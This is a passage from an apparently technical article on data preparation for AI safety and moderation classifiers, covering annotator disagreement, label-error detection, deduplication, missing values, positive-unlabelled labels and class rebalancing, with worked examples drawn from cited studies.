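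| Labels | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Overall accuracy | Confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 58% | 69% | 0.71 |
| Soft | 80% | 58% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Per annotator | 83% | 55% | 69% | 0.50 |

The first classifier would seem 80% accurate if a builder tested it only on unanimous posts. The researchers conclude that changing the training labels can't solve the problem and that builders should change the annotation scheme, for example to a five-point scale of harm. But their accuracy measure puts the alternatives at a disadvantage because it counts the majority label as the truth. When a vote splits two to one, a randomly chosen panel member agrees with the majority only two-thirds of the time. Soft labels are meant to produce better probabilities, and the last column suggests they help a little. The per-annotator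 model was the least overconfident, but it was right on only 25% of disputed posts with the majority label "offensive", compared with 45% for the majority-label model. Muhumuza and colleagues suspect that reward models have a similar problem, but they did not test any.

With better probabilities, a model can decline to give a verdict when annotators would probably disagree, as *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) describes. Average accuracy would not show whether this helps the people or topics that a classifier serves worst. In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (2024), a classifier trained on majority votes had an average accuracy of 79% on one task but 60% on its worst group of examples. A method that learned to weight the annotators did better on both measures, but it also used a training objective that gives extra weight to the worst group, so the improvement can't be attributed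 to soft labels alone.

### When disagreement is an error

Soft labels treat every annotator's vote as a legitimate opinion, which may not suit a platform that enforces a written policy. If the policy allows quoting a slur to criticise it, an annotator who marks the quotation as hateful has made a mistake.

Muhumuza and colleagues looked for signs of such mistakes in the words that HateXplain's annotators highlighted to justify their labels. Pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive highlighted much the same words as pairs who agreed. This suggests that they read the post the same way but disagreed about when an offensive post counts as hateful, though it doesn't show whether one of them misunderstood the definition.

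OpenAI made the definition clearer by holding regular sessions on borderline cases and adding rules and examples to the annotators' instructions. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions led annotators to rely on their own judgement, which produced inconsistent labels that were harder for the model to learn from. The team also audited the labels. Because a random sample would contain very few harmful items, auditors checked ten items in each category that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model scored above 0.5. The first ten reveal items that annotators wrongly marked as undesired, and the second ten reveal some of the harmful items they missed. Neither group includes harmful items that both the annotators and the model missed.

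### Suspected label errors

Audits cover only a few items, so builders also use models to search for wrong labels. *Protect* (2025), which describes a guard for businesses, attributes high rates of false positives and false negatives to the keyword-based labels in many publicly available safety datasets. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that large language models could identify naturally occurring label errors in datasets of film and product reviews with high precision.

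A common method is confident learning, which *Confident Learning* (2019) set out. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) gives a plain account of the steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data and score the rest, rotating until every item has a score from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, set a threshold equal to the average probability that the model gives that class.
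3. Find items with one label whose probability for another class exceeds that class's threshold.
4. Estimate from these how many labels are wrong, remove the suspects and retrain.

For example, suppose a dataset contains 900 safe messages, 90 ordinary threats and 10 threats in coded language, all correctly labelled. The model gives ordinary threats a harm score of 0.9 and coded ones 0.1. Safe messages have an average harm score of 0.15, so their average probability of being safe is 0.85, which becomes the threshold for the safe class. The model gives each coded threat a 0.9 probability of being safe, which is above the threshold, so the method treats all ten as safe messages mislabelled as harmful.

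Deleting these examples initially leaves the classifier's recall on the full set at 90%, because it already missed them. But a better model can no longer learn from them, and if the builders also clean the test set, recall appears to rise to 100%. The separate threshold for each class accounts for a class that the model is generally unsure about, but not for an unusual group within a class.

Tests of error-finding methods can miss this problem. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* notes that many such tests use artificial errors, and *Confident Learning* describes benchmarks that flip labels uniformly at random. A randomly flipped label is usually on a typical item, where it is easy to spot. The theory behind confident learning allows some classes to have more errors than others, but assumes that within a class, an item's content doesn't affect its chance of being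 mislabelled. But annotators probably mislabel implied threats more often than open ones.

Software security has a similar imbalance, since most code has no known vulnerability. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) points out that models learn the common class faster, so correct but rare examples can have the large training errors that usually indicate a wrong label. It proposes trusting every positive label and looking for mistakes only among the negatives. A safety team could do the same if people had checked its harmful examples, but this would be a poor choice if the labels came from a keyword list.

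Reweighting can restore the class balance after examples are removed, but it doesn't bring those examples back. *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017) removes the lowest-scoring positives and the highest-scoring negatives, then increases the weight of the remaining examples to match the estimated class balance. If 20% of truly harmful items were labelled "safe", each remaining harmful example would count 1.25 times. In the example above, all of the added weight would go to ordinary threats.

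### How safety teams use these filters

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI looked for labelling errors by splitting their training data in two, training a model on each half and using it to score the other half. They flagged items whose score contradicted the label. Auditors checked a random portion of the flagged items, and if more than 30% had the wrong label, annotators relabelled all the flagged items. A coded threat that the model misses can keep its correct label, provided the annotators recognise it. The procedure can't find an error that is common in both halves, because both models learn it. It also leaves errors outside the audited portion uncorrected when the audit finds an error rate of 30% or less. If 250 of 1,000 flagged items were mislabelled, most of those errors would probably stay.

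*Shieldstral* used an open-source language model to check the public datasets' labels, both for harm in general and for each category, and removed every example where the model disagreed with the label. This probably removed many wrong labels. It also removed any correctly labelled harm that the model failed to recognise, which is the kind of harm that a new guard most needs to learn. The published experiments compare training data, training methods and ways of merging models, but they don't compare models trained with and without this filter.

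For images, the same team set a lower evidence threshold for keeping violations than for keeping safe images, because violations were rare and safe images were plentiful. This keeps more of the rare harmful examples but also leaves more false labels in the harmful class.

*Protect* describes relabelling by a teacher model, which could change a text's label from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Relabelling keeps more of the data than deletion does, but a wrong new label does more damage than deleting the example. If the teacher relabels a coded threat as "safe", the new classifier learns to classify coded threats as safe.

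SafeLens, a guard for video, provides a test of the filter itself. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SAFELENS*, started with the public part of SafeWatch, a dataset of about two million videos labelled mostly by machine. When they reviewed a random sample, they found errors such as unverified medical claims with the label "safe". They then estimated each training video's influence, meaning whether training on it would help or harm the model's answers on 644 validation videos. They kept a video only if it met two conditions:

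- its average influence on validation videos of its own category was positive;
- its average influence on all validation videos was not negative.

The filter kept 48,337 videos, roughly 37% of the public part. On a separate test set of AI-generated videos, average accuracy over seven categories was 76.7% with the filter and 73.9% without it. This is good evidence that the filter helped overall.

The second condition could still make the filter discard videos that are useful for small categories. Only 30 of the 644 validation videos show illegal activities. Suppose a training video has an influence of +10 on each of these and −0.5 on each of the other 614. The total is 300 − 307 = −7, so the filter discards the video even though it would have been very useful for detecting illegal activities. Nahin and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost some correctly labelled videos. They report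 the final system's accuracy in each category, but compare the filtered and unfiltered data only on average. A gain of 2.8 points in that average is compatible with a 10-point loss in one category if the other six each gained about 5.

The closest evidence on how filtering affects individual classes comes from image classification, where filters mostly aim to shrink a dataset rather than correct it. *DRoP* (2024) tested several filters on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One of them, Dynamic Uncertainty, removed the most examples from the classes that the model classified least accurately. Average accuracy stayed high, but accuracy on the worst classes fell sharply. This effect was much weaker with some other filters.

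*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) found almost no harm from removing 20% of ImageNet, a larger image collection, with three different filters. Accuracy stayed similar in nearly all of the 1,000 classes and dropped very slightly in those that had been hardest. The two results are compatible, because *DRoP* also tested much heavier pruning, keeping as little as a tenth of the data. SafeLens discarded more than half of its videos, which is closer to the heavier pruning.

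### Labels that come from a detector

Error filters assume that most labels are right. This can fail badly when builders run an existing detector over a large pool and treat whatever it flags as harmful, without human review. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured such a failure with financial data. Their detector looked for sudden moves in the price of stock-index futures, as a sign that an official economic announcement had just come out. Since the announcement times are public, they could check every detection. They ran the same detector on three pools of candidate times:

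| Pool | Candidates | Share with a real announcement | Detections | Real detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays, for jobs figures | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Mid-month business days, for inflation figures | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18.3% |

The detector's measured precision in the last pool was 0.183, whereas validation on the first two pools would have led one to expect 0.955. Given the detector's false-positive rate of 36%, Bayes' theorem predicts 0.177.

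The same arithmetic applies to moderation. At a base rate of 1%, the very good classifier from the first section had a precision of 48%, so just over half of the "harmful" class in a dataset made from its flags would be safe content.

These false examples follow a pattern. In the financial data, Huang and colleagues reproduced the pattern's shape, though not its full size, by running the detector on random price movements. Similarly, a moderation detector that overreacts to the word "kill" would put many safe uses of "kill" in the harmful class. A new classifier trained on those labels would learn the same overreaction, so its predictions would match the wrong labels when builders used it to look for errors.

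Builders also can't assume that false examples make their results look worse than they should. In Huang and colleagues' data, the false events made the effect of announcements look smaller by one measure and larger by another. The best protection is for people to check a random sample of the flagged items from each source separately. Across the three pools, 59% of detections were false, but that figure doesn't reflect the rate in any one pool.

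### Duplicates

Builders remove duplicates so that a classifier doesn't memorise a few repeated messages and the same message doesn't appear in both the training and test sets. Deduplication changes the class ratio whenever one class contains more copies than the other. This could easily happen with spam campaigns and with widely shared jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules.

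Suppose a collection has 9,000 safe posts and 1,000 harmful ones, and 600 of the harmful posts are copies of one scam. If 8,500 of the safe posts are distinct, deduplication leaves 8,500 safe posts and 401 harmful ones, so the harmful share falls from 10% to 4.5%.

Removing the duplicates lowers a flexible classifier's scores mainly for posts that resemble the scam, which now has one example instead of 600. Posts similar to the 400 other harmful posts should not score lower, because those 400 are all still in the training data. A simpler classifier is less able to treat the scam separately, so its scores may fall for harmful content in general.

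Leaving the copies in causes a different error. If builders choose a random 20% of the posts for testing, the test set will contain about 120 copies of the scam and 80 other harmful posts. A classifier that has memorised the scam and catches half of the rest will have a recall of 80% (160 out of 200). If the scam appears only in the training set, measured recall is 50%. The higher figure may be right for a platform where the same scam is still circulating, but it is a poor measure of how well the classifier will handle new harm.

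Builders can deduplicate before splitting the data and store the number of copies of each item. They can then train on the distinct items and use the counts to estimate performance on real traffic. Counting copies separately for harmful and safe items also shows how much deduplication will change the ratio of harmful to safe items. If copies of the same text have different labels, people should check them, because keeping only the first copy would leave the label to chance.

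Builders also have to decide what counts as a duplicate. Shieldstral's training data pairs the same text with different questions, which teaches the classifier how the categories of harm differ. A filter that compared only the texts would delete all but one of the examples for each text.

BeaverTails, a public dataset of chatbot responses labelled safe or unsafe, contains many prompts that appear more than once with different responses. To pair harmful responses with safe alternatives, *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) grouped the responses by prompt and discarded every prompt that lacked either a safe or an unsafe response. This suits the paper's purpose, but it removes prompts that produced only unsafe responses, and those may be the most dangerous. The paper then formed every possible pair of one safe and one unsafe response within each group.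 A prompt with three safe and three unsafe responses yields nine pairs, while one with a single safe response and five unsafe ones yields five. The method therefore gives extra weight to prompts on which the chatbot was inconsistent.

### Small categories

A category with a few dozen examples is hard to learn and hard to test, so builders may drop it or merge it with a larger one. The usual metrics barely register the loss. At the rates in Markov and colleagues' random sample, a million items would include 300 hateful threats, or 0.03%, among some 34,000 undesired items. Suppose that a classifier catches 240 of the threats, and that after builders drop the category it catches none, with no other change:

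| Metric | Change |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | falls by 0.024 percentage points |
| Recall on all undesired items | falls by 0.7 percentage points |
| Recall on hateful threats | falls from 80% to 0% |

If builders delete examples of threats from the training data, the classifier may still catch many threats because they resemble other hateful content. It learns to let threats through if builders instead keep those examples with the label "safe".

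Merging categories is usually the milder choice, and it can make labels more consistent. In HateXplain, combining "hateful" and "offensive" would settle 43% of the disputes. But the classifier then gives both a single score, so an operator can no longer set a low threshold for threats of violence, to catch nearly all of them, and a higher one for insults. Markov and colleagues kept separate outputs for the most severe kinds of sexual, hateful and violent content, and found that clearly defined subcategories could also reduce disagreement. Builders who merge categories for training can keep the original labels in the test set to measure recall on each category.

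### Filters on the base model's training text

Most guards start from a language model whose developers have already filtered its training text, often to remove toxic material. This filtering can affect how well the guard learns.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of the same text. They removed toxic documents with Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, at thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They then fine-tuned every model on the same toxicity datasets, so any consistent difference had to come from the earlier filtering. Models trained without toxic documents produced less toxic text but were worse at identifying toxicity.

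Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found the same relationship by adding toxic text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts rose. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate toxic from harmless text. These classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model with 25% 4chan posts than for the one with none. The models with more 4chan posts also trained on more text overall, which may account for some of the improvement.

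Toxicity filters can also remove harmless text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites an analysis of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, which found that filtering was associated with fewer mentions of groups vulnerable to discrimination. A guard whose base model was trained on few ordinary mentions of a group might plausibly be more likely to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. The analysis did not test this, because it examined only the text.

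Developers now also filter dangerous knowledge out of training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual medical words and word fragments from the training text. The effect grew with model size, and the largest models lost as much medical ability as they would have from a 7,000-fold cut in training compute. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering text related to biological threats durably removed that knowledge, but filtering toxic text did not reliably prevent toxic behaviour.

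A guard may need some of the knowledge that filtering removed to tell a dangerous biology question from a routine one. Developers could still train Rathi and Radford's filtered models to behave appropriately on medical topics, which is somewhat reassuring. But recognising that a question is medical is easier than judging whether it is dangerous. Guard builders could test whether the missing knowledge matters by repeating Longpre and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered base model on the same safety data and comparing their recall in each category.

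## Filling in missing values, labels and context

Some examples that pass the filters are missing information, such as the age of the account that posted them, a label for one kind of harm, or the surrounding conversation. Most classifiers can't process a blank, so builders or their software fill it in, perhaps with an average, the label "safe", or the label of a related item.

### Why a value is missing

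Statisticians distinguish three patterns, which Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, define by what the chance of a gap depends on:

- *Missing completely at random*: every item has the same chance of a gap. For example, a server fault deletes the report counts of a random 5% of posts.
- *Missing at random*: the chance depends only on things the builders have recorded. For example, a platform starts counting reports when an account is a week old, and it knows every account's age.
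- *Missing not at random*: the chance depends on the missing value itself or on something else unrecorded. For example, a platform stores report counts only from three upwards, so a gap means a count of zero, one or two.

Jeong and colleagues think most real gaps are of the last kind. Builders can't tell from the data alone which pattern applies, so they have to find out how the platform records each value.

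Some missing entries have no true value. Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, describe a survey in which people were asked how promptly they got care only if they had been ill or injured. For everyone else, there is no correct answer to estimate. Similarly, a day-old account has no true average number of reports per month.

### How a filled-in value moves the boundary

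Suppose a platform has 1,300 labelled posts and wants to use the number of past reports against each author. New accounts, which wrote 300 of the posts, have no count. For the other 1,000 posts, the mean count is 2 and the median is 0. A flexible classifier that sees only this number learns the share of harmful posts at each value:

| Author's past reports | Posts | Harmful | Score if gaps stay marked | Score if gaps become 2 (mean) | Score if gaps become 0 (median) |
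|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No count | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

With a threshold of 0.3 and missing values marked as missing, the classifier flags posts by new accounts and by authors with six or more reports. Filling in the missing values with the mean lowers the boundary, so the classifier also flags posts by authors with two reports, including 180 safe posts. Filling them in with the median stops it from flagging any posts by new accounts, and recall falls from 90% to 36%.

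Builders can mark a gap with a *missingness indicator*, an extra feature that is 1 when the value is missing and 0 otherwise. In a linear model, the indicator adds a constant to the log-odds. This model fits the table fairly well if each gap is filled with 0:

log-odds = −3.5 + 0.5 × reports + 3.9 × indicator

A new account gets log-odds of 0.4, or a score of 0.60. If the missing value were filled with the mean of 2 and the indicator were removed, the same model would give the account a score of 0.08. Feng and colleagues point out that adding an indicator amounts to letting the model learn what value to fill in. Here that value is 3.9 / 0.5, or 7.8 reports.

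The live system also has to fill in missing values the way the builders did in training. If the builders filled them in with the mean but the live system uses 0, posts by new accounts will score 0.02 instead of 0.40. Jeong and colleagues prove that such a mismatch can make a model's errors unequal across groups even if they were equal in training.

### Whether better guesses help

Builders could estimate missing counts more accurately, for instance by predicting them from an account's other details. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) proved in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* that this is unnecessary with unlimited data; a powerful enough learner reaches the best possible predictions after almost any imputation, whatever the pattern of missingness. The result extends to classification. It holds because a filled-in value can mark an entry as missing. If the mean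 in the table had been 1.9, no real author would have had that count, and a flexible classifier could have learned that 1.9 means "new account".

Feng and colleagues show that imputation can take almost 33 percentage points off the accuracy of the best classifier that meets a fairness condition, whatever the imputation method or amount of data. This is compatible with Le Morvan and colleagues' result, though it seems to contradict it, because the two concern different kinds of features. Le Morvan and colleagues assume continuous features, for which a filled-in value almost never coincides with a real one. Feng and colleagues use a discrete feature and fill each gap with one of its possible values, as in the table. Many account features are counts or categories, so Feng and colleagues' result is more relevant to them.

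Le Morvan and colleagues show that, even with continuous features, the best prediction rule may jump abruptly at filled-in values, which makes it hard to learn from a finite dataset. They ran simulations with 50 features, 100,000 training examples and half of the values missing. When the chance that a value was missing depended on the missing values themselves, adding missing-value indicators to ordinary imputation markedly improved neural networks' predictions.

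In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) measured how much predictions improve when missing values are filled in more accurately. On 19 real datasets, they deleted 20% or 50% of the values at random, filled the gaps with four methods of varying quality, and trained three kinds of model. They scored both the filled-in values and the predictions by R², the share of variation explained. Raising the R² of the filled-in values by 0.1 typically raised that of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, the strongest model, an increase of 0.3 for the filled-in values raised the R² of the predictions by about 0.0075.

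Adding an indicator of which values were missing generally helped, even though these gaps carried no information. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that the indicator lets the model use a different rule when a value is only a guess. In another test, where whether a value was missing depended on the value itself, better guesses helped even less. These models predicted quantities such as demand for shared bikes, not harm, but the results suggest that a safety team should add indicators before it tries elaborate imputation.

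### Errors that fall on one group

Two ways of filling in missing values can have the same overall accuracy but lead to errors for different people. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) used the records of 36,296 intensive-care patients, with results from up to 67 laboratory tests. They filled gaps with either the mean for all patients or the mean for the patient's own ethnic group (Black or non-Black), then trained a logistic regression to predict death within the following week. AUROC was 0.745 with the overall mean and 0.744 with group means.

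They then supposed that a hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest risk scores, and calculated what share of the patients who died would have missed out:

| Value in the gap | Indicators | Black patients missed | Other patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | no | 27% | 37% |
| Group mean | no | 46% | 35% |
| Overall mean | yes | 22% | 30% |
| Group mean | yes | 46% | 27% |

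The figures for Black patients are imprecise, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 percentage points, but their direction is striking because analysts often use group means to protect minorities. Jeanselme and colleagues explain how this can backfire. A group's mean reflects only the members with recorded values, who may differ from the rest. Suppose a platform calculates a risk rating for a new account only after a complaint. The recorded ratings then come from the most suspicious new accounts, and filling the gaps with their mean would make ordinary newcomers look suspicious too.

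However, in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025) found that the pattern of missing values had no significant effect on fairness between groups. They used three datasets about credit, criminal justice and income, and deleting incomplete rows gave the fairest results on average. But a live moderation system must classify a post even if its author has no history, and in the example above, deletion would remove 54% of the harmful training examples.

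All of this evidence on filled-in features comes from simulations or from tabular data unrelated to moderation, so we can only infer that it applies to account features.

### Unmarked harm counted as safe

A missing label is easier to overlook than a missing number, because many datasets record "not harmful" and "nobody checked" the same way. Builders confuse the two when they merge datasets that cover different harms. For example, if annotators checked a post only for hate speech but it encourages self-harm, the merged dataset will mark it as safe in the self-harm category.

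Merging can cause the same problem within one category. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines sixteen hate-speech datasets that follow different guidelines, using only the labels "hate" and "neutral". Three of the datasets distinguish offensive posts from hateful ones, but the merged data labels both as hate. If any of the other datasets defines hate narrowly, its offensive posts are labelled neutral.

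Platforms' own labels have gaps too. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected posts from the social network Bluesky along with its moderation labels. They judged 27 of 1,000 random posts unsafe, but Bluesky had labelled only six. They also picked 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and judged 346 of them unsafe. A builder looking for safe examples similar to the harmful ones might choose such posts, and more than a third would have the wrong label. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) warns that large unlabelled image collections are mostly safe but contain many inappropriate images.

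The effect on scores is simple if the labels cover a random share *c* of the harmful items and no safe ones. A classifier that treats every unmarked item as safe learns to predict the label, not the harm:

score = *c* × probability that the item is harmful

If only 60% of harmful items are labeled harmful, an item with an 80% probability of being harmful scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and isn't flagged at a threshold of 0.5. Only items with a probability of at least 83% are flagged, and no score can exceed 0.6. As with majority labels, the ranking doesn't change, so AUROC won't reveal the problem. Calibration won't reveal it either if the test labels have the same gaps.

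In 2008, Elkan and Noto proposed correcting each score by dividing it by *c*. Builders can estimate *c* by averaging the classifier's scores on labelled harmful items that it didn't train on. This estimate is right only if those items are unmistakably harmful, with true probabilities of being harmful close to 1. If their true probabilities average 0.9, the estimate is 0.54 instead of 0.6, and the correction turns a score of 0.48 into 0.89 instead of 0.80.

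*Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) builds on another version of the method, which retrains the classifier. Each unmarked item enters the new training data twice, once as harmful and once as safe, with weights that add up to 1. The item that scored 0.48 gets a weight of 0.62 as harmful and 0.38 as safe. The harmful weight is below 0.80 because the lack of a label is some evidence that the item is safe.

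Both versions assume that every labelled item is truly harmful and that the labelled items are a random sample of all harmful ones, as *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) explains. Neither assumption is likely to hold in moderation. Majumdar and colleagues judged only 84% of a sample of Bluesky's labelled posts unsafe. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) notes that people may label certain examples because those are easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

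Suppose that labels cover 90% of overt harm and 30% of implied harm, and that the two are equally common, so that *c* is still 0.6 overall. If an overt item and an implied item each have an 80% probability of being harmful, the overt one scores 0.72 and the implied one 0.24. Dividing by 0.6 gives 1.2 for the first, which is impossible for a probability, and 0.40 for the second, which still passes the threshold. The missing labels have also changed the ranking, and dividing every score by the same number can't restore it.

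Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, propose the weaker assumption that labelling is random among items that share certain attributes. For merged data, one such attribute could be the source dataset, and each dataset would then have its own *c*. If a dataset's annotators never looked for self-harm, its *c* for that category is 0 and no correction is possible. Builders can instead record the label as unknown and leave those items out when they train the self-harm output. To estimate *c* without either assumption, they can have people check a random sample of unmarked items.

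Another option is to predict the labels that individual annotators would have given to items they didn't see. *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (2023) tested three ways of doing this. The filled-in votes changed the distribution of labels significantly and tended to make later models worse at predicting individual, average and majority judgements. They helped only when used as extra examples in a language model's prompt, and only for annotators who had labelled few items.

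### Prompt labels used as response labels

Builders of a guard that screens responses may have labels only for the prompts, so they might give each response its prompt's label. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured the error this can introduce. They gave about 6,000 prompts from four public sources to seven open-weight models and had another language model judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent.

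The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of 41,944 pairs. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. These figures imply that copying each prompt's label to its response would correctly mark about 97% of the harmful responses, but only about 7% of the responses marked harmful would be harmful. The rest would include refusals, so a guard trained on the copied labels could learn to flag a model for declining a dangerous request.

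The judge doesn't seem to cause the gap. Two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs and agreed with the judge on 95% and 93% of them, but with the prompt labels on only 61% and 57%. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap. About 84% of the malicious prompts came from datasets of prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions but may not ask for anything harmful, so the gap might be smaller for a collection of plainly harmful requests.

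Response labels don't transfer between models either. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one of seven models, only 18 drew one from all seven. Builders who regenerate responses with a newer model need to label the new responses.

### Missing text and conversation

Harmful-meme detection provides direct safety evidence on missing inputs. Software often misreads the text in memes. Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, tested three text-recognition programs and found word error rates of 52% to 81%. They then removed the text from a growing share of test memes about Covid-19. These are the F1 scores, in percent, of an existing detector called MOMENTA and of their own:

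| Memes with text | MOMENTA | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| 70% | 70.4 | 71.7 |
| 50% | 63.5 | 68.1 |
| 10% | 43.0 | 61.0 |
| 0% | 38.1 | 59.1 |

The new detector processes text and image separately through the same layers and adds the results. If the text is missing, it uses the image alone, with no substitute text. Builders who tested only on memes with complete text would prefer MOMENTA. Misread text also lowers scores. On a harder task with three levels of harm, replacing the correct text with text extracted by one program lowered MOMENTA's F1 from 52.1 to 40.8 and the new detector's from 54.2 to 50.0.

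Mishra and colleagues measured how well safety classifiers perform when the response is missing or cut short. They fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with full responses, choosing a method for each to handle the rarity of harmful examples. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC fell from 0.885 with the full response to 0.052 with only the prompt, barely better than random ranking. The other four fell from 0.65–0.71 to 0.38–0.51. Classifiers trained on prompts alone might do better, but the study didn't train any.

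A partial response was much more useful than none. With the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they reached with the full response. Most of the responses probably showed early whether the model would comply. Seeing only the start wouldn't help when a response begins harmlessly and turns dangerous later, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could arrange this.

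They shortened responses only in testing. Cutting training examples to a maximum length can also make their labels wrong, because the label usually describes the whole text. If all the harmful content in 10% of harmful responses comes after the cutoff, then 10% of the examples labelled harmful will contain only harmless text. Builders can avoid this by having annotators label the shortened text or by splitting long responses into parts and labelling each one.

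Missing earlier turns create a similar mismatch if annotators read the whole conversation but the classifier receives only the last message. Suppose that "do it tonight" is harmful in 5% of the conversations where it appears. Even with perfect labels, the best score for the message alone is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss every harmful case. Mishra and colleagues used only single prompts, so their results don't show how much accuracy guards lose without the earlier turns. Builders can measure this loss by scoring the same labelled conversations with and without those turns.

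## Changing the ratio of harmful to safe examples

Even after builders clean the data and fill its gaps, it may contain 99 safe examples for every harmful one. Many builders balance the classes, often to 1:1, because they worry that the classifier will otherwise learn to label everything safe. They can drop safe examples at random (undersampling), repeat harmful ones (oversampling), or make errors on harmful examples count more (class weighting). A fourth method, SMOTE, creates new harmful examples by interpolating between existing ones. In the ideal case, the first three methods raise every score by a known amount and change nothing else.

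### The shift in log-odds

Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar messages are harmful, so a perfect classifier gives all 1,000 a score of 0.10. If builders keep all the harmful messages and one in 99 of the safe ones, about nine of the 900 safe ones remain. Harmful messages now make up 100 of the remaining 109, and a classifier trained on the new data learns to score such messages 0.92.

In general, if *p* is the true probability and builders keep a fraction *b* of safe examples, the classifier learns this score:

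score = *p* / (*p* + *b*(1 − *p*))

The odds of harm, *p*/(1 − *p*), have been divided by *b*. On the log-odds scale, that is a constant shift:

log-odds of score = log-odds of *p* − ln *b*

Since *b* is less than 1, −ln *b* is positive and every score rises. Solving for *p* gives the inverse, which turns a score back into a probability:

*p* = *b* × score / (*b* × score + 1 − score)

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) gives both the formula for recovering the original probabilities after undersampling and the constant shift that undersampling causes in the log-odds. To balance a pool in which 1% of examples are harmful, builders keep 1/99 of the safe examples, which raises the log-odds of harm by ln 99, or about 4.6. If 10% are harmful, the shift is ln 9, or about 2.2.

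| True probability | Score after balancing, base rate 1% | Score after balancing, base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 8.3% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.5 means a 1% chance of harm, and a score of 0.9 means an 8.3% chance. The rows are in the same order in every column, so AUROC does not change.

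### Repeating, weighting and moving the threshold

Repeating each harmful example 99 times multiplies the odds that an example is harmful by 99, just as keeping one in 99 safe examples does. *Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) shows that in a two-class problem, only the ratio of the two classes' sampling rates matters.

A class weight has the same effect through the training objective. Most classifiers minimise log loss, which penalises a confident wrong score heavily. If errors on harmful examples count *w* times, the average loss for messages with true probability *p* is:

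loss = −*w* × *p* × ln(score) − (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − score)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest at:

score = *w* × *p* / (*w* × *p* + 1 − *p*)

This is the undersampling formula with *w* in place of 1/*b*. Developers sometimes miss this equivalence. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system that predicts an event with a base rate of 4.4%. Its developers rejected oversampling because it would distort the base rate, but they gave events a weight of about 22, which in the ideal case distorts the base rate just as much.

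Developers can get the same decisions by moving the classifier's threshold instead of changing the ratio. If 1% of the original examples are harmful, a classifier trained on balanced data and used with a threshold of 0.5 flags messages whose true probability of being harmful is at least 1%. A classifier trained on the original data flags the same messages with a threshold of 0.01, and its scores can still be used as probabilities.

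Choosing the threshold directly also makes builders decide how many false alarms they will accept to catch one real case. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) explains that a threshold of 0.1 means accepting up to nine. A threshold of 0.01 means accepting up to 99. Builders who balance their data and leave the threshold at 0.5 have made the second choice, perhaps without noticing.

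### Selecting by label or by content

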